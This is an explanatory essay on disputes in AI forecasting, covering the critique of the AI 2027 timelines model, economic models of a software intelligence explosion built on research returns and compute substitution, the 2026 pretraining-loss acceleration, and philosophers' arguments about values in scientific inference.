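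Even if models proved better than intuition, people would still disagree about which mistakes are worse. Jordan Vellón, a newcomer to the forum, asked whether rigour mattered when the species was at stake, and welcomed "just about any alarm that goes viral". Arepo worried that such alarm would help worsen relations between the United States and China and make nuclear war more likely. Evidence about the effects of alarm could narrow their disagreement, but they would still have to weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against the risk of nuclear war.

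Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, defends a third position, that a model can have serious flaws and still improve decisions. He accepts many of the criticisms and expects a superhuman coder substantially later than 2027, but says the AI 2027 arguments moved him modestly towards earlier dates. He thinks a model must reach a minimum quality to be useful, however poor its rivals are, and that this one does. JWS sees a more limited use for such models, exposing the arguments behind a forecast so that others can attack them. This dispute supports that claim well, since titotal could find the fault in the research speed-up only because the forecasters had written their assumptions down as code. But a model can be useful to critics in this way even if its dates aren't safe to act on.

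### How many parameters can eleven points support?

Titotal counted six adjustable numbers in a simplified version of the time-horizon method, nine in the full version, and about five more in benchmarks and gaps. His two curves had shown that the 11 measurements are too few to determine even three. He argues that a complicated model has to justify its complications. Otherwise its makers risk overfitting (matching accidents in the data) or "smuggling in the answer" they want.

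The charge of overfitting is weaker than it looks because, as Mowshowitz points out, the forecasters didn't fit many of these numbers to the past measurements. They took them from other evidence or guessed them. But that also means the 11 measurements provide no support for those numbers, so the worry that the forecasters built the answer into their assumptions remains.

The AI Futures Project agrees that simpler models are better, other things being equal, but argues that forecasters still have to judge any factor a model leaves out. If the program ignored AI's effect on research, the forecasters would adjust for it in their heads, where no critic could see it. A forecaster who extends a steady trend also assumes that doublings won't get easier, and that assumption can matter more than any other. When Vasco Grilo put it into the new AI Futures Model in December 2025, he got a forecast of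 2042 for an automated coder, at least ten years later than the forecasters' own medians.

Adding parameters can also make a model inconsistent, because each new guess can contradict another. In the benchmarks and gaps model, the forecasters estimated how long AI would take to master large engineering projects by assuming that its time horizon would double every three months at that stage. But titotal noticed that the doubling time was already three months about eight doublings earlier, so in the superexponential case it should have fallen to little more than a month by the later stage. The AI Futures Project conceded that he might be right, and later stopped estimating such gaps piece by piece.

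Mowshowitz proposes that forecasters have to justify a choice if, and only if, it changes the result. Part of this standard is checkable, since anyone can change a number and rerun the program, but someone still has to decide how far to change it. When the forecasters moved the ceiling of their RE-Bench curve from 2.0 to 1.75 or 2.25, the date when AI reached the target score of 1.5 moved by about half a year. With the ceiling of 1.4 that titotal considered, AI never reached the target. Whether the ceiling matters therefore depends on whether 1.4 is a reasonable value to try.

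Whether simple models have forecast better is a factual question. In January 2026 titotal thought the early evidence favoured them. He wrote that METR's plain exponential had held up for nearly a year and that AI 2027's superexponential prediction had not. This example soon looked much weaker, because Opus 4.6 came out within weeks and horizons have been growing much faster than METR's original trend. An exponential still fits, but only with a shorter doubling time than METR's original. One trend over 20 months can't show which kind of model forecasts better in general. Even if simple models did consistently forecast better, some people would still want a complicated one, because they can't use a single trend line to work out how a chip shortage would change the forecast date.

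### May forecasters adjust a fitted curve by hand?

Titotal objected that the write-up made the curve fitted to RE-Bench scores look like a major influence on the dates the forecasters entered, when its influence was tiny. Lifland is "strongly in favor" of adjusting a model by intuition, because forecasters often know things the curve leaves out. He thought the curve implied too much certainty, so his own range extended to 2031.

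A reader can accept adjustments in principle and still find Jurkovic's unexplained. According to the write-up, the curve probably overestimated progress slightly, because the first quarter of 2025 had passed without a new top score. That is a reason to expect AI to reach the target later than the curve suggested, but Jurkovic's range started and ended earlier. Even Mowshowitz, who defends the technique, found Jurkovic's dates unreasonably early.

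Forecasters could test whether adjustments help by publishing both versions of a forecast and scoring them later. AI 2027 is one informal case, because Lifland's personal median was later than the median from either of his models. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote that this adjustment had been right so far. That looks less certain now, because the whole group expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

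Anthony DiGiovanni asked why anyone should turn a vague intuition into a precise probability at all. Suppose a person can say only that the chance of some event is between 10% and 50%, and that one option is better if the chance is below 40% and another if it is above. Greenblatt would have them settle on a best estimate and generally act on it. DiGiovanni thinks any single number would be arbitrary, and that both options are permissible because each is better at one end of the range. Greenblatt thinks whether acting on precise estimates works well in practice is partly an empirical question. But for DiGiovanni, good results can't justify a number that the evidence doesn't support, so no track record would settle their disagreement.

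### How much should a bad fit to the past count?

Titotal ran the model backwards because, he said, 2025 is not a special time in the universe. If the equations describe how AI speeds up research, a simulation started in 2022 should give the same speed of research for that year as one run backwards from 2025. He accepted that most of the real measurements probably fell within the model's 80% range, but didn't think real data should be "an edge case".

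Mowshowitz makes a reasonable counterargument that an AI agent may be no help until it crosses some threshold and then quickly become very useful. If so, AI could have sped up research by only 10% by 2025 and still speed it up enormously soon afterwards, and a model of the later period needn't fit the earlier period. But he admits that the AI 2027 program didn't work this way and needed changing.

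The AI Futures Project calls backcasts an important exercise but not "a be-all end-all", because the only trend available for comparison is noisy and combines three different sets of tasks. It gives less weight to the oldest systems, and says the claim that GPT-3 had an 80% time horizon of two seconds seems wrong. Titotal had asked why two seconds should be meaningless when the forecasters' graph included GPT-3.5 at eight seconds, especially since leaving out the older systems made the curve look better. His suspicion is fair. A forecaster can have good reasons for dropping inconvenient points, but should give those reasons before seeing how dropping the points changes the fit.

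The two sides' standards are closer than this suggests. The group says it didn't make each doubling 30% shorter than the last in its new model partly because such a curve "backcasts poorly", so it too treats a bad enough fit as a reason to reject a number. The remaining disagreement is about how bad the fit has to be, which depends on the factual question of whether the same process drives progress before and after AI starts doing the research. If it does, a model that gets 2022 wrong will probably get 2028 wrong too, but if it doesn't, even a good fit to 2022 is weak evidence that the model will get 2028 right.

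### Did the presentation promise too much?

Titotal's harshest criticism was about presentation. He accused the forecasters of treating toy models "as rigorous research" and attaching them to a short story that went viral. AI 2027 came with five research supplements, public code and a statement that hundreds of people had reviewed the text. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Titotal wrote that a casual reader might take all the data and graphs as a sign that solid evidence supported the forecast.

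The AI Futures Project answered that it had never claimed this. The front page said that trend extrapolations and war games had "informed" the scenario, and a box beside it called predicting superhuman AI "an impossible task". The main graph of the timelines supplement also showed a third forecast, from the company FutureSearch, with a median of 2032. The group argued that if its work has value, it should present the work as clearly as it can, and that people who know the field understand such forecasts involve guesswork.

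But most of the million visitors don't know the field, and the group admits that the timelines supplement had no equally explicit warning. It has since added a statement that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The forecasters already knew this in April 2025 and could have said so in two or three sentences. Titotal has the better case on this point. The claim about reviewers could also mislead, because Lifland has said that almost none of the people who read drafts of the scenario looked at the timelines write-up.

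The two sides apply different standards of honesty. The AI Futures Project went through titotal's examples and found passages that were unclear but no "straight-up misrepresentations". This is correct for the RE-Bench dates, which readers could find in a table. titotal thinks a write-up also shouldn't leave an ordinary reader with a false impression. A survey could show what impression readers got by asking them how much of the forecast came from data, but neither side cites one. Even if most readers had been misled, people could still disagree about how far writers are responsible for readers who skip the supplements.

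Higher standards also take time. Lifland had meant to replace the sketched graph with a real run of the model, but ran out of time before the deadline. More months of checking would probably have caught the bugs, but a forecast about 2027 is less useful the closer to 2027 it appears. Lifland thinks it was reasonable to publish an imperfect model so that others could see the reasoning and build on it. Mowshowitz treats the public criticism that followed as the peer review, but one of his readers replied that most people who will ever read AI 2027 read it before that review.

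### Is "bad" a fair word?

The AI Futures Project admits to "a few outright errors" but denies that they make the model bad. It mainly argues that large corrections are normal in this field. It says that fixing the inputs of an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson moved the median date for AI that transforms the economy from about 2040 to about 2030. A correction of 27 months is modest compared with that, though it would not be by the standards of physics.

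The model can therefore be both bad and the best available, and the two sides could agree on every fact about it but still disagree about whether to call it bad. Lifland called it the world's "state-of-the-art", added "unfortunately", and challenged others to do better. Future scores could show whether he was right to rank it first. But titotal could accept that ranking and still conclude that nobody should take any forecast in this field very seriously, which is close to what he wrote.

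People also argued about whether the word "bad" belonged in the title. Mowshowitz thanked titotal for an excellent critique but said the title would have conveyed strong disagreement without it. He quoted a defence by the AI researcher Neel Nanda, who pointed out that many people read only the title. In Nanda's view, titotal was mainly telling the wider community that these models didn't deserve their prestige, and a gentler title wouldn't have done that. Mowshowitz agreed that the title was a good way to lower the models' status but said he hoped for a different goal.

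The forum post *please reconsider your use of adjectives* used titotal's title as its example and asked writers to say "I disagree" or "I doubt" instead. One commenter objected, more practically, that "bad" gives the reader no idea what is wrong with the models, and would have been happy for the title to call them misleading if titotal thought they were. This is the most useful criticism of the word, because a reader can check whether a model is misleading in some particular way. It applies only to the title, since the critique itself gives its reasons at length.

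Another factual question is whether harsh words make modelers less willing to respond. They didn't deter Lifland, who replied the same day and paid a bounty. The remaining question is whether a critic may use a title to lower a work's standing. Anyone who objects to that should probably also object to AI 2027, which used a gripping story to make people take early dates more seriously.

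## Why do models of AI takeoff reach opposite answers?

In the AI 2027 timelines dispute, both sides could run the code, and they came to agree about most of what it did. Disputes over takeoff models are harder to settle because the models' answers depend on two quantities that nobody has measured well. A modest change in either can switch the forecast from explosive progress to slowing progress.

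The models describe a feedback loop. AI systems do AI research and find better software, which here means algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets a company run more, or more capable, AI researchers on the same chips, and these find further improvements. If each round takes less time than the last, progress accelerates without any new chips, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each round may take longer. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle".

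### The return to research effort

The return to research effort, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. Efficiency doubles when the same chips can do twice as much, and cumulative research is all the research that people and AIs have done so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses a standard equation from the economics of growth:

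$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

*A* is software efficiency, *E* is the current research effort, and *θ* sets the overall speed. *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. *λ* is 1 if twice as many researchers get twice as much done, and less than 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The return *r* is *λ*/*β*.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, research effort is proportional to software efficiency, so the right-hand side is proportional to *A* raised to the power *λ* − *β*. If *λ* is larger than *β* (that is, *r* is above 1), growth speeds up as the software improves.

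The same result is easier to see in doublings, with *λ* set to 1. Each time the software doubles, so does the number of AI researchers. But each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. The table applies this to an invented case in which the first doubling takes four months.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
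|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 15% longer | 82 months |
| 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 25 months |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 14 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. When *r* is above 1, infinitely many doublings take a finite time, as in the superexponential curve of the AI 2027 timelines model. No real program can become infinitely efficient, so the equation describes at most the early part of a takeoff.

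### What people have estimated

The 0.83 in the table is Epoch AI's estimate for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

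Epoch AI also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, and its median estimates for these were all above 1. But it gives more weight to the chess result, because in each of the other areas it had only an average growth rate, which amounts to a single data point, and it measured effort by counting paper authors.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) attributes the range from 1.2 to 1.9 to later work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their figures in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. For language models they counted papers on language processing, but language models also depend on ideas from other fields, such as a design feature called residual connections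 that owes much to computer vision. Counting academic research more fully would probably raise *r*, because academic research has grown more slowly than research at the companies, and slower growth in effort for the same progress means a higher return. They also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, which may have stopped being true when reasoning models arrived.

People draw different conclusions from these numbers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Epoch AI thinks it "very plausible" that *r* is above 1 for software, but says the data aren't strong evidence for an explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds a "coherent pathway" to an explosion and says the high stakes justify serious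 attention.

These three positions are closer than they sound. If the best estimate of *r* is slightly above 1 but very uncertain, an explosion is possible, the evidence for it is weak, and someone worried about the consequences will still want to investigate it. Part of the disagreement is evaluative, because it concerns how much evidence people should require before taking a danger seriously.

### Can researchers replace chips?

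The equation above has a large gap because it treats researchers as the only input to research, when AI researchers also need chips to run their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several things that could hold the loop back: human labour for tasks AI can't do, data, and chips for experiments, for training and for running the AI researchers. Most of the debate has been about chips for experiments.

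Economists describe how well one input replaces another with a production function. Let *L* be research labour, *C* computing power for experiments, and *a* the weight on labour. Then research output is

$$F = \left[aL^{p} + (1-a)C^{p}\right]^{1/p}$$

The substitution parameter *p* is 1 if labour can replace computing power perfectly, and it falls without limit as the two become harder to substitute for each other. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution, *σ* = 1/(1 − *p*), instead. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *C* stays at 1 while AI increases labour from 1 to 100, or to a million.

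| *p* | *σ* | Output when *L* = 100 | Output when *L* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | About 2 | About 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | About 30 | About 250,000 |

Output starts at 1 in every row. When *p* is −1, output stays below 2 no matter how many AI researchers the company runs, because they spend their time waiting for experiments. When *p* is 0.5, the extra researchers find ways around this bottleneck.

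Both arguments have some merit. More researchers can choose experiments more carefully, design them better and learn more from small ones. Sceptics answer that an idea eventually has to work in a large, expensive training run, and that more thought can't substitute for one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how *r* and *σ* together determine whether an explosion can happen. If *σ* is above 1, an explosion needs *r* above 1, as before. If *σ* is exactly 1, it needs *r* multiplied by labour's share of research to be above 1. If *σ* is below 1, output has a ceiling, and an explosion can happen only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better. They think this condition is fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

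Setting *σ* to 1, the middle case, is enough to reverse the answer. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of *r* from OpenAI's growth after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year, while spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and staff about 2.3-fold. They guessed that computing accounts for two-thirds of research costs. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the weighted growth in the two inputs gives an *r* of about 0.96. But if the chips stay fixed and *σ* is 1, only labour's third of the input grows, so the relevant figure is about 0.3. The same correction reduces the earlier figure of 1.9 to about 0.6. All their estimates are then below 1, and the change comes from an assumption about *σ* that they adopted as a baseline without measuring it.

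### One data set, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they looked at how the companies responded. If chips are a good substitute for researchers, a company should buy far more computing power per employee as chips get relatively cheaper.

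Companies used about 2.6% more computing per employee for each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing, which gives a *σ* of 2.58. A *σ* this high means labour and computing power replace each other easily, so a software intelligence explosion looks possible.

They then changed one assumption. Researchers need larger experiments to learn anything useful about larger AI models, so the input that matters may be the number of experiments near the size of the best current model. Computing became cheaper, but these experiments grew so quickly that the price of each one rose faster than wages. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that researchers couldn't do without the experiments. This version gives a *σ* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would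 mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

In the earlier example, where labour rises from 1 to 100, output rises about 35-fold if *σ* is 2.58 and stays at 1 if *σ* is zero. The two estimates differ because of what each counts as an input, not because of random error. Whitfill and Wu give two standard errors for each estimate, and the larger is 0.66 for the first and 0.42 for the second. Several variations on each calculation did not change its conclusion.

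The available data can't show which of the two equations is right, because the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu had one report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-sized experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that their second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The second equation also uses training compute to explain research compute per employee, even though the research figure is just a third of the training figure. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation, but this isn't very reassuring, because it is partly explaining a number with itself.

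The first version uses better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the result, and the result changed completely. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions, which seems right.

### What experiments could measure

Better records would help with some of this. A company knows how much computing power its researchers used last year and could replace the assumed third with the actual figure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks companies for another figure. Many new algorithms help large models more than small ones. If a company compares this year's large model with last year's smaller one, part of the apparent software gain comes from the larger scale, and a company with a fixed number of chips wouldn't get that part.

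In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with three times last year's computing power, and last year's algorithms would have needed ten times last year's computing power to match it. The software therefore looks 3.3 times as efficient. When the company tests the new algorithms at last year's scale, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. On those numbers, an *r* of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. Davidson expects the real correction to be small because computing power grows little between measurements. He guesses that companies measure progress every few months, though they know the actual interval.

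Ho and Whitfill also want experiments. A company could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much less those with small budgets discover, which would provide direct evidence about *σ*. It could also check how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Testing this at the largest scale would be expensive because it requires a training run of that size.

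They also proposed measuring how much software progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026) have since done this for small models in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They paired each year's public training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public data from the same period, and compared the resulting models on fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

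Ho and Whitfill had said that a result like this could make an explosion less likely, but Patel and Han don't read it that way. They point out that the main value of new recipes may have been to make much larger training runs possible, which small models can't show. They also mention Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many improvements in data by trial and error. People can therefore accept the experiment's result and still disagree about what it means for takeoff.

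Other modelling choices are harder to test by experiment. Economists designed the equation behind *r* for whole economies, in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Takeoff models apply it to a world where that number grows many thousandfold in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that an unlimited supply of researchers would finish everything at once, though some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Whitfill and Wu's data have a similar problem. Computing power grew faster than staff in the years they studied, but in a software intelligence explosion the number of researchers would grow rapidly while the chips stayed the same.

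Most of these models also include the number of AI researchers but not their ability. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably change little. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) deals with this by separating improvements that get more research out of each chip from improvements that reduce the share of tasks only people can do. But it leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so it can't be used to judge whether those shortages would stop the feedback loop.

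### How two inputs moved a forecast by ten years

The forecast from Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model shifted by ten years while *r* and *σ* stayed the same. The AI Futures Project cited this shift to show that large corrections are normal. *Takeoff speeds update* describes two different kinds of change behind it.

One change corrected the growth rate of effective compute. The original interactive model used a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's later figures put it at about 12-fold. Davidson had estimated that effective compute must grow a millionfold to get from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them. Without any speedup from AI itself, that takes 15 years at the old rate and less than six at the new one. This correction moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

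The other change was a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, although the update describes such estimates as "hard to ground empirically". This assumption alone moved the date to 2032, a larger shift than the corrected trend produced. With both changes, the model gave late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending, the update estimates about 2030, with scenarios from 2026 to 2035.

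Comparisons of takeoff models depend first on which output one reads. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a Monte Carlo median of 2045 for the arrival of AI that could do all cognitive work, and a median of 3.6 years to reach that point from AI that could do a fifth of that work.

### What the speed-up of 2026 shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and the figures look at first like evidence of the feedback loop. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and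 by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The ratio is so high partly because the earlier figure is so low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, but nearly all the improvement came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

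In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden change. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research all at once and caught up on computing power. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in the graph, in much the same terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing.

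Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan (2026) published in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, is a partial check on gw's claim about OpenAI. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps partly because it had already been falling steadily. This is roughly what one would expect if gw is right, although the two companies measured loss on different text.

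Loss also doesn't capture a good deal of progress. Kaplan notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's broad index of capabilities still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's bends at the point where OpenAI's loss does.

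The capability scores do show earlier accelerations, but their cause is in dispute too. A November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) notes that each company's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. OpenAI's speedup came with reasoning models, when AI agents weren't yet good enough to do much research, so Anthropic's may be the same change arriving a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise finds that the acceleration coincided with reasoning models, though it was absent from one of the four measures tested, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

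This directly challenges METR's estimate that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist didn't, which is a reason to give its estimate more weight, but because of the redactions, outsiders can't check whether that evidence rules out the alternative.

Even if METR is right that AI caused the acceleration, that wouldn't show that *r* is above 1, because progress can also speed up at first when *r* is below 1. If AI multiplied a company's research effort by ten and *r* were 0.5, software would at first improve ten times as fast. Each doubling would then take twice as long as the last, and after three or four doublings progress would be back to its old pace. If *r* were 1.5, the first few months would look much the same, but progress would then keep getting faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*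 concluded in September 2026 that the gains from automation hadn't yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Companies also keep adding chips, which speeds up progress whatever *r* is, so one year of fast progress won't be enough to tell the two cases apart.

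## Can the facts in a forecast be separated from value judgements at all?

Whitfill and Wu found two equations that could both describe the same four AI companies but give opposite answers about takeoff. Anyone who needs a forecast has to choose between them or give each some weight, and the data aren't enough to decide how. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about whether scientists can make such choices without judging what would be good or bad for people. If they can't, many cruxes that look factual are partly evaluative.

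### Accepting a claim or reporting its probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't, because the scientific method itself requires value judgements. He didn't rely on scientists' choice of problems or their feelings, since a defender of neutral science can place those outside the method. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". For example, people should want far more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the builders of the first atomic bomb had wanted to be that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they hadn't wanted to be surer.

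Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite lesson, that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all but should report how probable they are. Suppose tests suggest that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If the scientist reports a probability instead, the doctor and the vet can make their own decisions.

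Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted Rudner's point among the weightiest objections to his own view. He also admitted that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is on the given evidence.

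Rudner's objection is weaker against holding a probability than against publishing one. A forecaster can be 55% confident of something without first deciding that 55% is accurate enough. Publishing the number requires that decision, and the forecaster will reasonably spend longer checking the number if a mistake could do more harm.

### When a forecast is high enough to act on

Jeffrey's division of labour works well once everyone agrees on the probability. Let *p* be the probability of some danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *M* the cost of a miss, meaning the extra harm if the danger is real and nobody acts. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of doing nothing is *pM*. Acting is therefore better when

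$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Mara and Joel, the invented pair from earlier, disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Mara thinks it is 20 times as bad and Joel thinks it is 4 times as bad, so this gives a threshold of 4.8% for her and 20% for him. At their shared forecast of 10%, she acts and he doesn't, but the disagreement gives neither of them a reason to change the forecast.

However, *M* depends on facts as well as values, because it reflects how much harm acting would prevent. Suppose Mara learns that a warning would prevent only a fifth as much harm as she had assumed. Her *M* falls from 20*F* to 4*F*, and she now has the same threshold as Joel, although she cares about the harm as much as before. People who seem to disagree about which errors are worse may instead disagree about how well warnings work.

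### Choices that come before the probability

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that Jeffrey's division of labour comes too late, because scientists have already chosen a method, sorted the data and interpreted them before they have a result to report. A mistake in any of these choices can harm people, and the officials who use the result never see most of the choices. Douglas's examples come from research into whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats.

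Researchers have to decide how big a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as a real effect. With a strict standard, they will miss more real effects, which leads to too little regulation and harms public health. With a lax standard, they will report more effects that aren't real, which costs industry money unnecessarily. Larger studies would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of just 200 rats cost about $3 million.

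Even counting the tumours took judgement. Pathologists examined the same slides of livers from rats given dioxin in 1978 for a study by Dow Chemical, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and got different counts each time. The 1990 team used a new classification that was supposed to be clearer, but its seven members still had to settle cases by majority vote. Calling every borderline growth harmless makes dioxin look safer than calling every one cancer. Researchers can usually prevent bias by hiding which rats got which dose, but here visible liver damage showed which rats had received the two highest doses, where most of the borderline cases were.

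The closest parallel to AI forecasting is the choice of a curve relating dioxin dose to cancer risk. Rats on the lowest dose didn't get significantly more cancer than undosed rats. Dioxin may be harmless below some threshold, or the study, with 50 rats at each dose, may have been too small to detect a rise of one percentage point, which would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed the risk shrinks steadily towards zero. Like titotal's two curves through METR's 11 measurements, both dioxin curves were plausible readings of the data, and the dioxin curves differed where there were no data.

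Douglas limits the role of values in science. In her view, the consequences of an error can affect how much evidence a scientist asks for, but they are never evidence themselves, so wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it. Values also have no role when an error is very unlikely or would affect nothing outside the research.

### When values move the forecast itself

Even this limited role can distort a forecast. Suppose a steady growth curve gives a 10% chance of the danger by 2029 and a superexponential curve gives 40%. Mara believes there is a one-in-five chance that the superexponential curve is right, so her forecast should be 16%. But she is afraid of underestimating the danger, so she gives the two curves equal weight and publishes 25%. Joel, whose threshold for acting is 20%, acts on her forecast, but he wouldn't have acted on 16%. His decision depended on her values,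 though he thinks he combined her facts with his own values. Mara also counts the harm of missing the danger twice, once in her forecast and again in her own threshold.

This is a strong reason to keep judgements about how bad each error would be out of the weights. It also partly answers Douglas, because a forecaster who can give weight to both curves doesn't have to accept either. But the forecaster still has to choose the weights. If the evidence is compatible with any weight from 10% to 60% on the superexponential curve, Mara's forecast can be anything from 13% to 28%. She may choose a number near the top because she is cautious, without realizing that caution is the reason.

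The choice of a prior, the probability someone assigns before seeing new evidence, raises the same problem. Suppose the new evidence is four times as likely if the danger is coming as if it isn't. A prior of 5% then rises to 17%, and a prior of 20% rises to 50%. Joel would act only in the second case. Jeffrey noted that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had tried to make the link between evidence and probability a matter of logic, but that even Carnap had to choose among several formulas and called this a practical decision.

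The choice of milestone is less of a problem. People choose a milestone because they think it matters, which is a value judgement, but probabilities for different milestones don't contradict each other. The risk is that readers compare them anyway. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction next to Dario Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Things can go very badly without human extinction, so the two men could agree completely about the future.

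### Shared criteria, different weights

Scientists can disagree about which theory is better even if they ignore the practical consequences of being wrong. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1977) listed five criteria that scientists share for judging theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He thought that each was imprecise and that they often conflict.

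Kuhn's main example is the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, and Copernicus's, with the Sun there. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died, so accuracy didn't decide the choice. Ptolemy's system was more consistent with the physics of the time, which required a stationary Earth. Which system was simpler depended on the measure used. Predicting a planet's position took about as much work in either, but Copernicus needed only one circle to explain the general pattern of a planet's motion, while Ptolemy needed two.

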